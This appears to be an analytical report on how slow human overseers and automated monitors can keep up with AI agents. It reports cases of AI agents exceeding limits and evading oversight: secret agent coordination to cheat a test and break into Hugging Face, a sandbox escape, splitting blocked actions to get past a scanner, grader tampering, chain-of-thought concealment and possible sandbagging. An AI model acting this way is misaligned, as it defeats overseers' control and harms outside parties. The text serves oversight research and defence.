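The revert rate can stay at 1% while the share of bad changes doubles from 4% to 8%, if people undo an eighth of them instead of a quarter. We don't know whether this happened at the company, but a team might well notice a smaller share of bad changes when fewer people read the code. People will notice a fault that crashes the program anyway, but they may miss one that slowly corrupts records or makes the program harder to change next year. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because lenient reviewers merge more.

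If the failure rate stays constant, tripling the number of changes also triples the number of failures. The extra output may justify more errors that programmers can undo in a minute, but for a failure as serious as a leaked customer database, the number matters more than the rate.

### Do people choose what to skip?

The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and an ambitious target, so it may be an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. The share reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80% for work without visible signs of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for work with such signs, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. People who ran many agents at once had the lowest rates, with fewer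 than 30% of their pull requests reviewed. In repositories that stayed active throughout, their rate was about 40%. The same kind of contributor had a rate of about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their lower rate is partly due to the people and not the agents.

A falling review rate does less harm if reviewers skip the less risky changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found some evidence that they try to. In projects that merged some work without review, people skipped reviewing 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rates were much lower and hardly varied with the type of change. Reviewers seem to treat agents' test changes as low-risk, which may be a mistake, since automated checks often depend on those tests and a bad test could let many later faults through.

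*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in the open-source projects it studied closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little previous ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This pattern is harder to defend, because a project that triaged by risk would probably review those contributors' work more slowly and closely than core members' work.

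### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined how people supervise agents while they work. Claude Code, the company's agent, normally asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. The main finding, reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, is that experienced users approve automatically more often and also interrupt more often. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

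The longest stretches of unsupervised work (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users were still in frequent contact with the agent.

Users who stop approving every command may be getting less careful, or they may be learning to supervise better by watching the whole task and stepping in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* leans towards the second explanation. The rise in interruptions seems to support it, but the interruption rate could rise even if users objected to fewer actions in total. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she can object only by interrupting.

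The experienced group also contains more users whose tasks suit the agent, since someone who found it unreliable would probably stop using it long before her 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that some of the change may reflect users adjusting a cautious default setting to their taste. It also reports that interventions by Anthropic's staff fell over time from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have improved, or staff may have paid less attention. To tell which, we would need to know how many harmful actions each kind of supervision stops.

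### What approval prompts catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replace an ordinary prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

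The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people protecting real projects might do better. Part of the decline over a session could come from people who click quickly, since they see more prompts and so make up more of the later data. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated monitor. Even if real users did several times better than the testers' 13.6% catch rate, approval would still be a weak safeguard.

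The same users look much more attentive when they review plans, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries about 0.19 bits on average, while one that is "yes" 61% of the time carries about 0.96 bits. Answering a hundred command prompts therefore takes a lot of effort but gives the agent little information, about a fifth as much per decision as reviewing plans.

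Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Lee did much the same when he tested Claude Code.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The test ran in supposedly isolated environments, with some safeguards turned off to show the agents' full abilities. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

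Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 of the agents used an unsanctioned message board they had devised to help each other cheat on the test. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was an offshoot of the cheating. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or about eight a minute over six days.

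OpenAI's report gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event | Days from start of break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts staff to unusual activity; they let the test continue | −14 |
| July 5 | After an outage and another alert, staff take the affected service offline | −6 |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | −4 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | 0 to 2 |
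| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack without knowing who is responsible | 5 |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects it to the attack and begins to contain it | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |

OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack had ended. Part of the delay came from tracing the attack to its source. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some stolen passwords and keys that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face answered that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

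The earlier dates don't fit the explanation that the agents were simply too fast for their overseers. In late May, an internal team saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet without permission. The June alert came a day after agents first took over an internal service. Staff investigated the alert, connected it to the test and learned that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call team then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Yet OpenAI says that when staff repaired the service in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents weren't aware of the message board or of what the communication meant.

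The essential warning, that agents were secretly working together and getting out, would fit in one sentence. Some people at OpenAI knew most of this two weeks before the break-in, but either it didn't reach the people who could act on it or they didn't grasp its importance. Faster reading would not have helped much with either problem. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

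Throughput became a serious limit when people tried to find out what had happened. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. Reading eight hours a day at 238 words a minute, they could together have covered about two million words. That is 29 words for each message and file, with no time left for the agents' much longer records of their own reasoning. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators called a manual analysis in that time "completely infeasible" in their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

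Hugging Face had a similar difficulty with its own log of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events. The Record reports that the company's security team tried to analyse them with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

### The oversight gap

How common such cases become depends on how fast the need for oversight grows compared with the supply. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They apply the term to AI research, but it fits other work too. They also distinguish the oversight an organisation achieves from its *capacity*, meaning the understanding, staff and tools it could use. A company may leave much of its capacity unused to save money or through negligence.

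Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more work that needs review, may make more mistakes than people, and may leave staff with less first-hand knowledge of the code. But they could make fewer mistakes as they improve, and they free people from routine work to do more checking. Agents keep far more detailed records than human employees, and a company can monitor them continuously, which people would find intolerable. Chan and colleagues compare the better outcome to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complicated programs that still do roughly what they intend.

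Nobody has a unit for oversight, and the answer can change with the unit chosen. In figures from He and colleagues, if every pull request needs a written comment from a person, the shortfall rose from 61 to 245 for every 100 original pull requests. If an automated review is enough, the shortfall fell from 81 to 50. Both results cover the same company and period, so whether the shortfall grew or shrank depends on what we think an automated review is worth.

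Chan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking at changes in the need for oversight instead of its absolute level, since people disagree about how much safety is worth how much delay. They propose using several measurements together, including how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert controls, and how many errors later turn up in work that passed review. The error count would be the most informative about quality because it measures what review missed, but they expect it to take the most effort.

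### Do agents push people out of the loop?

The gap could also widen because overseers get worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that this is already happening, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper updates Bainbridge's argument. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can follow, so she starts to approve by rules of thumb, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As the agent does more of the work, she practises less and loses track of what is going on, so her approval becomes a weaker check as she has more to approve.

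Unlike Bainbridge's machines, AI models are trained on human feedback, and developers often judge agents by whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, simplified summaries that make careful checking less likely. The next model would then be harder to oversee, even though nobody had designed it that way. This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and don't show that it has changed a deployed agent.

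Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. The first point seems right. The second is less certain, because users have already adapted in one way, by moving from approving commands to interrupting the agent. It is unclear whether this change makes them safer.

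Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs are needed but won't solve the problem, because people seldom study explanations closely and a wrong explanation can make them more confident in a wrong answer. They also don't expect better-aligned models to make oversight unnecessary, since no one has shown that such models are possible and regulations require oversight now.

The evidence is strongest for fatigue and weakest for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session because of tiredness or habit, which a break might reverse. Much of the evidence for longer-term decline comes from studies of other activities, such as one that measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, or from developers' own accounts. To test for lasting loss of skill directly, researchers would have to spend a year or more following people who oversee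 agents and measuring how many planted errors they catch when rested.

### Throughput, latency, attention and incentive

These cases involve four kinds of failure, which we can tell apart by asking what would have prevented the harm. In a throughput failure, the overseer was working hard but had too much to read. In a latency failure, she would have made the right decision, but too late. In an attention failure, she had the information in time but didn't take it in. In an incentive failure, she could have checked but gained more by not checking.

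| Case | Main failure |
|---|---|
| Flash Crash, final seconds before the pause | Latency |
| Knight Capital, before the market opened | Attention |
| Knight Capital, during trading | Latency, made worse by a wrong diagnosis |
| Code review at He and colleagues' company | Throughput and incentive |
| Approval prompts in Claude Code | Attention |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 11–20 | Latency |
| Investigation of the break-in | Throughput |

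The decision to let OpenAI's test continue in June is hard to classify. Staff received the alert, paid attention to it and responded in time, but still made the wrong choice. They may have been reluctant to stop the run, but the published account doesn't support that explanation over an honest mistake about what the activity meant. Like Aguirre's fern, an overseer who doesn't understand what she is seeing can fail with any amount of bandwidth.

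One kind of failure often leads to another. Reviewers with too much to read start to skim and keep skimming even on quiet days, so a throughput problem becomes an attention problem. When a company adds an approval prompt to avoid acting too late, reviewers have more prompts to answer and give each one less thought. Inferring the cause from the last mistake is therefore risky. A manager who sees a reviewer approve a bad change in ten seconds might send her to vigilance training, when her real problem is that forty more changes are waiting for review.

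Incentives are the hardest to see in the data because people who skip a check seldom record why. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the target counted only merged pull requests, so a developer who spent a morning reviewing code carefully would have added less to the official figure than one who spent it merging. A Claude Code user is in a similar position on a smaller scale, because she wants the task finished and is also the only person checking it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the two roles to different people.

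Lee argues that people check carefully when they bear the consequences of mistakes. That incentive is relevant here, but it isn't enough on its own. Knight Capital was losing $10 million of its own money a minute, and its staff badly wanted to stop the losses.

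## Can automated monitors do the watching for a slow overseer?

A program can check an agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them, and it doesn't tire after fifty prompts, so it could relieve people who can't keep up. The monitor would check every action, stop those that are clearly wrong, and pass a small number of the rest to a person. Anthropic's monitor, which blocks about one decision in 47,000, works roughly like this. But harmful actions are rare, so even a monitor that is only occasionally wrong can still send people far more false alarms than they can read.

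### Beer's two remedies

Stafford Beer worked out the general idea for companies in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), starting from Ashby's law. A manager has far less variety than the operations she manages, so she has to reduce the variety that reaches her, for example with a monthly summary, and multiply the effect of what she sends back, for example with a standing rule that a thousand clerks apply. Beer called these *attenuation* and *amplification*.

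An automated monitor applies the overseer's rules to many actions and reduces how many she has to review. If she rules that no agent may send customer records outside the company, the monitor checks a million actions against that rule and reports only the doubtful ones to her.

In Beer's *viable system model*, the same structure repeats at every level, so a division contains departments organised like the division. Most problems stay at the level where they arise. When a unit's performance differs significantly from what it is capable of, an *algedonic* alert (from the Greek for pain and pleasure) goes to its managers, and if they don't act in time, it goes to the level above. Beer also required every channel to carry relevant information faster than its source produces it. When the source is fast and the reader is slow, this is possible only if something discards nearly all the material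 before it reaches the reader.

Beer's alerts compare numbers, such as the 60 tonnes a factory could make and the 40 it made. A monitor for AI agents often has to judge whether code or prose breaks a rule, so it will make more mistakes.

### Ten thousand alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. Its monitor has a *catch rate* of 90%, so it flags nine of the ten. It has a *false-alarm rate* of 1%, so it also flags one harmless action in a hundred. The number of alarms is

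10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 9 + 10,000

The monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly, but only about one in 1,100 of its alarms is real, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one.

If people can review 200 alarms a day and pick them at random, they will come across a real one every five or six days. In that time, the agents will have taken more than fifty harmful actions. For people to review every alarm, there can be at most 191 false ones besides the nine real ones, so the false-alarm rate must be no higher than

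(200 − 9) / 999,990 ≈ 0.019%

The monitor can flag only about one in 5,200 harmless actions, which means its false-positive rate has to fall by a factor of 52. The table assumes reviewers recognise every harmful action they look at.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Harmful actions found in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 0.09% | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 1.8 |
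| 0.019% | 200 | 4.5% | 9 |
| 0.001% | 19 | 47% | 9 |

Even in the third row, 21 of every 22 alarms are false. One reviewer working an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each alarm. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones, and the same could easily happen to people who review alarms.

Most monitors score each action, and the company chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. A higher threshold lowers both the share of harmful actions flagged and the rate of false alarms. Suppose it cuts the number of harmful actions flagged from nine to five, and false alarms to 195 a day. People then find all five, compared with one every five or six days before. So an overseer who can review few alarms may catch more harmful actions with a monitor that misses more of them. But the other five still go ahead unseen, so this is acceptable only if the company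 can tolerate them.

Another solution is to have a second, more careful monitor recheck the alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real ones and 1.9% of the false ones, people receive about 198 alarms, eight of them real. Rechecking only the alarms also keeps the cost down. If the careful monitor costs a hundred times as much per action as the quick one, running it on every action would multiply the cost by a hundred, but running it only on the alarms would roughly double it. The alarm figures are right only if the second monitor is just as good on the cases that confused the first, which may well be false.

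At Anthropic's blocking rate of one in 47,000, a million actions would produce about 21 blocks, which people could easily review. But a monitor that blocked 21 of those actions at random would have the same rate, so we can use the rate to estimate the reviewers' workload but not what the monitor misses.

### Reading the whole sequence

The calculation treats each action as harmful or harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes why this doesn't work for agents that run for hours or days. The company had been internally testing a model that kept trying when earlier models would have given up. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results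 on GitHub.

In another case, a scanner blocked an action the model attempted, and the model achieved the same result through smaller steps that the scanner didn't recognise. The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting round the scanner. A person reading the whole record would have seen this at once, but the scanner examined one action at a time.

OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the actions seem likely to cross a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

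Reading whole sequences takes more throughput than it may seem. A monitor that checks 1,000 actions one by one reads 1,000 records. One that rereads everything so far after each action reads

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 records

If it does this only after every hundredth action, the total falls to 5,500, but up to 99 actions can pass between checks. A monitor could also keep a running summary, but the summary might leave out a detail that later matters. Monitors therefore face the same choice as the overseer between reading everything and answering quickly, although they have far more capacity.

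OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no rates, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, which did no damage because it timed out. The low rating may be fair for what happened, but it is little evidence of what the monitor would let through next time. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. It says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but it doesn't report the number of false alarms before or after.

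### An hour to answer

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to much more of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a staged system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Only the cases that remain after these checks are reported to people.

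OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Beer's alerts also have a time limit, but when it runs out they go to a higher manager instead of triggering a pause. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the break-in that it was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

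The two steps together allow an hour between detection and a pause. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, so this schedule suits harm that builds up over hours or days. For faster harm, the monitor has to be able to stop the process on its own.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In August, OpenAI required it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, OpenAI required monitoring of all tool use. The technical report set a goal of monitoring every workload that connects a model to tools. The August post gives the computing power used and the response times, but no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

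According to OpenAI, the new system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote fairly openly about their plans in their reasoning. But OpenAI tested the claim on an attack it already understood, and a fair test would also count the false alarms the system would have raised in the same weeks.

More warning would also have helped only if people had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, including the June alarm, which staff linked to the test and didn't act on. The new rule, which stops the activity unless people can show that the alarm is false, might have changed the outcome. But the same staff might have taken the link to the test as evidence that the alarm was false.

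### A model that reveals less

Much of this monitoring relies on the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. This text can reveal why an agent did something, which its actions often don't. If an agent does poor research, for example, a monitor that sees only the result can't easily tell an honest failure from a deliberate one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, released in September, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what the reasoning contains. In one test reported in Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026), researchers asked models to solve a problem while following an arbitrary rule about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to about a thousand tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and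 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor.

The researchers also compared monitors that saw different parts of the record. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. Astra can also do more than Sol without reasoning in words. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but this isn't very reassuring, because part of the gain came from cases where the researchers had told the model to hide a forbidden act and Astra was worse at concealing it. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

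Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether the model's design is to blame. Astra reportedly does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which alarmed safety researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues called the alarm undue. OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architecture changes don't explain why Astra controls its chain of thought better. That doesn't answer the critics' broader question of whether some of the reasoning is never written out.

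Researchers also tested whether Astra could get past the monitors if it tried. They gave it a programming job along with a sabotage task that it was told to keep hidden. Astra almost never escaped a monitor that could see the whole record and had no limit on false alarms. The monitoring system that OpenAI actually uses has to select which alarms to send to the security team, and Astra had some success at staying below that threshold. The escalation calculation would lead us to expect this, since the monitor with the best catch rate is also the one whose alarms people would have the least time to read.

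The scores in the card also hide this problem. OpenAI's measure is essentially the catch rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor doesn't flag. For the monitor with 10,000 false alarms a day, the product is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. For the one whose alarms people can review, it is 0.9 × 0.9998 = 0.900. These results are almost equal, although the first monitor is close to useless.

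### What the flags measure

The closest figure to one from real use comes from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had Astra and Sol each do the next part of the work with simulated tools, and ran its monitor on the results.

| Flags by severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher (a reasonable user would strongly object) | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
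| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |

At Astra's rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags at severity 3 and 136,000 at lower levels. A team that can review 200 flags a day would get through a third of the severity 3 flags and have to leave the rest to software.

OpenAI concludes that Astra misbehaves about half as often as Sol. But its researchers judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less. The number of flags, like the number of reverts in code review, depends on both how much goes wrong and how much of it somebody notices. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases and only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often.

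Such a steep fall is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Astra also did better in tests based on its actions. In one, the researchers put an out-of-bounds server beside a nearly impossible hacking task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the server 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. So Astra is probably better behaved, but we can't tell from the flags by how much.

Outside reviewers haven't measured how well OpenAI's monitor detects misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, both examined Astra before its release, but they tested the model's behaviour. METR (2026) reviewed the Hugging Face transcripts, but it too was studying the agents. It took no payment for the review, though it accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth. An independently measured catch rate for the monitoring system would be more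 useful than any of OpenAI's current figures.

### Who watches the monitor?

One objection to automated monitoring is that it only moves the problem from the agent to the monitor. An overseer who is too slow to watch an agent is also too slow to watch a monitor that keeps pace with it. If she added a second monitor to watch the first, she would need a third to watch the second.

The overseer doesn't have to watch the monitor while it works. An agent writing a program can go wrong in countless ways, but its monitor may have to answer only one question, such as whether an action sends data outside the company. A monitor with such a narrow task can be a simpler program, and the overseer can test it beforehand on recorded actions, at her own speed. Even if the test takes three weeks, no agent is waiting for her. For the simplest monitors, such as one that checks whether a payment goes to an account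 on an approved list, engineers may even be able to prove that the code is correct.

The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to test. If the monitor raises no false alarms on about 15,700 ordinary actions, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below the required 0.019%. She only needs to read the actions the monitor flags.

The catch rate is harder to measure. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful action a day among roughly 990,000 that raised no alarm. If the overseer checked 200 of those at random every day, she would find a miss about once in fourteen years. Spot checks are therefore nearly useless for measuring a good monitor's misses, so she has to plant harmful actions and count how many it catches. If she plants 100 and it catches 90, the true catch rate for actions of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

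OpenAI reserves its monitor's highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. So far, only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered it. No real case has turned up, which is good news, but it means the only evidence of how well the monitor handles the most serious cases comes from examples that people or models invented.

A monitor's test results also go out of date, because the agent changes with every new model. A monitor that did well on Sol's long chains of thought may do worse on Astra's short ones. Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model could reason. Because of this, and because it had only three days for its work, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the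 model's alignment.

So the reply to the regress is a good one for simple monitors, but companies also use complex ones. In the system card's tests of how readable each model is, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, a model that had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. A large language model can judge whether a long sequence of actions amounts to something forbidden, which a narrow program can't, but testing it is about as hard as testing the agent. It also reads text the agent wrote, which gives the agent a way to influence it. OpenAI found that agents had tampered with their own outputs and records during training to mislead the programs that graded them, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

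Giving simple and complex monitors different jobs removes some of the difficulty. OpenAI's tests suggest that many severe kinds of misbehaviour can be recognised from the destructive action alone. A narrow program that the overseer has tested thoroughly could guard against those. A large model's judgement would then matter mainly for subtler harm, where a mistake is less likely to be disastrous, though a long series of small acts of sabotage could still add up to a disaster.

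### Three monitors with the same blind spot

No monitor is perfect, so it makes sense to use several. OpenAI argues in its technical report for multiple, overlapping and independent controls, because agents then have to get past all of them at once. How much this helps depends almost entirely on how independent the controls are.

Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, two monitors both miss 1% and three all miss 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of harmful actions are of a kind that none of them can recognise. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, so on the other 95% of actions it must miss a share m, where

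0.05 + 0.95m = 0.10, so m ≈ 0.053

With n monitors, the share that all of them miss is 0.05 + 0.95mⁿ.

| Monitors | All miss, unrelated errors | All miss, 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | practically none | 5% |

With ten harmful actions a day, three independent monitors would let one through every hundred days, but three with the shared blind spot would let one through every two days. Adding seven more monitors with the same blind spot would make no noticeable difference. Extra monitors also raise more false alarms. If any one of three can raise an alarm and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, people could face nearly 30,000 false alarms a day.

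A company can't tell which column it is in from the monitors' individual catch rates, because each monitor catches 90% in both. It has to run all the monitors on the same planted actions and count how often they miss the same ones. Even then, it learns only about the blind spots that somebody thought to test.

AI monitors probably share blind spots, because companies often build them from similar models, trained on much the same text, and sometimes from the same family as the agent. OpenAI says that misbehaviour in coding usually comes from an agent being too eager to finish and reading its instructions too permissively. A monitor with the same habits might read the instructions the same way and find nothing wrong. In one of the sabotage tests, a specialised monitor saw the full record and still accepted Astra's claim that a forbidden change was a permitted test. Adding a second monitor inclined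 to believe the same explanation would not have helped.

The figures are even worse if the agent is trying to avoid detection. A 90% catch rate is an average over test cases. If the agent can work out which tenth of its options the monitor misses and uses only those, the monitor catches none of them. OpenAI warned in its July post that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system.

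Giving monitors different kinds of evidence therefore helps more than adding monitors that use the same evidence. If the chain of thought is empty, every monitor that relies on it fails, but a network log still shows that data was sent out. In the sabotage tests, monitors with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught far more than those with access only to its reasoning. OpenAI is investigating detectors that read a model's internal activity as a possible alternative to reading its chain of thought.

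But for some kinds of harm, the other records may contain no evidence. An agent that deliberately does mediocre safety research sends no data anywhere and breaks no access rule. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes the system card as saying that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already underperforming on safety work it doesn't like. His worry doesn't establish that this is happening. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as its main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer, but much of the evidence that Astra is well aligned comes from tests that a model of this kind could deliberately pass.

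## How can a system be designed so that a slow overseer is enough?

Monitors miss some harmful actions, and people can respond only so fast. An organisation can still arrange the process so that a fault can't do intolerable damage before the overseer responds. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the few outcomes the organisation must prevent, and decide how large a loss of each kind it could bear.
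2. Estimate how fast each loss could grow if the process did the worst thing its permissions allow.
3. Measure the overseer's latency, including nights and holidays.
4. Compare the loss that could build up in that time with the loss the organisation could bear. If it is too large, change the process or the oversight and compare again.

The list should be short because, by Ashby's law, an overseer needs less variety when fewer outcomes count as different.

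An overseer's latency is easy to underestimate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's plan can't catch a mistaken detail in a command the agent writes later. The latency for that kind of mistake is the time until somebody looks at the commands or their effects. The paper recommends measuring what overseers detect, how long they take and how well the system recovers, because having an approval button shows very little about how well oversight works.

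*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests giving overseers cases with known answers and checking how many errors they catch under their normal workload. Repeating the test without time pressure would show whether more time would help. A reviewer who catches 30% of planted errors at her usual pace but 90% with an hour for each needs more time. More time won't help her if she catches 30% either way.

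### An agent that pays the bills

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers from an account that holds $3 million. It makes 2,000 payments a day, averaging $500 each. The company could bear a loss of $20,000 from one fault. The bank accepts one payment per second, each up to $1,000, so a fault could empty the account in 50 minutes. A monitor alerts the finance manager at once, but at night she may take twelve hours to act.

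| Design | Most that a fault could cost before she acts |
|---|---|
| No limits, response in 12 hours | $3 million |
| No limits, response in 10 minutes | $600,000 |
| Cap of $42,000 an hour | about $500,000 |
| 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts | $90,000 |
| Cap and hold together | about $15,000 |

To keep the loss to a tolerable $20,000 without changing the process, the overseer would have to respond within 20 seconds at any hour. A night shift that responded within ten minutes would still allow thirty times that loss.

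The cap equals the company's average hourly spending. A daily cap of $1 million would allow the same total but protect less, because the agent could spend one day's allowance just before midnight and the next just after. To be enough on its own, the cap would have to be about $1,700 an hour, which would cover only 4% of the bills.

The hold works because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Suppliers the company has paid before will usually return an overpayment, and the figures in the table assume a 97% recovery rate for that money. The company might never recover a payment to a stranger, so the bank holds any payment to a new or recently changed account for 24 hours, during which the manager can cancel it. The only loss is then the unrecovered 3% of payments to known suppliers, which would be $90,000 if the whole account were paid out, or about $15,000 under the cap.

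These changes slow payments only a little. If 40 payments a day go to new accounts, each arrives a day later, which hardly matters for a bill due in thirty days. A batch of 500 ordinary invoices would take six hours to go through under the cap.

The design depends on the alert, because if nobody noticed the fault for three days, the held payments would go out and the agent could empty the account despite its cap.

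The loss in this example grows steadily, but others grow exponentially. Suppose an agent changes production software and introduces a fault that corrupts records. Other programs copy the bad records, and their number doubles every hour. After twelve hours, one bad record would have become 4,096. Capping the agent's changes would barely help, because the other programs do the copying. Stopping the copying or restoring last night's backup would limit the damage.

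### What each tool costs

Caps on spending or speed reduce the harm a process can do before a slow overseer responds. They don't slow the process until it reaches them, and then work queues. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a softer version, in which a coordinating program requests a manual review when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual. Work continues at full speed until then, but the overseer has to answer the request.

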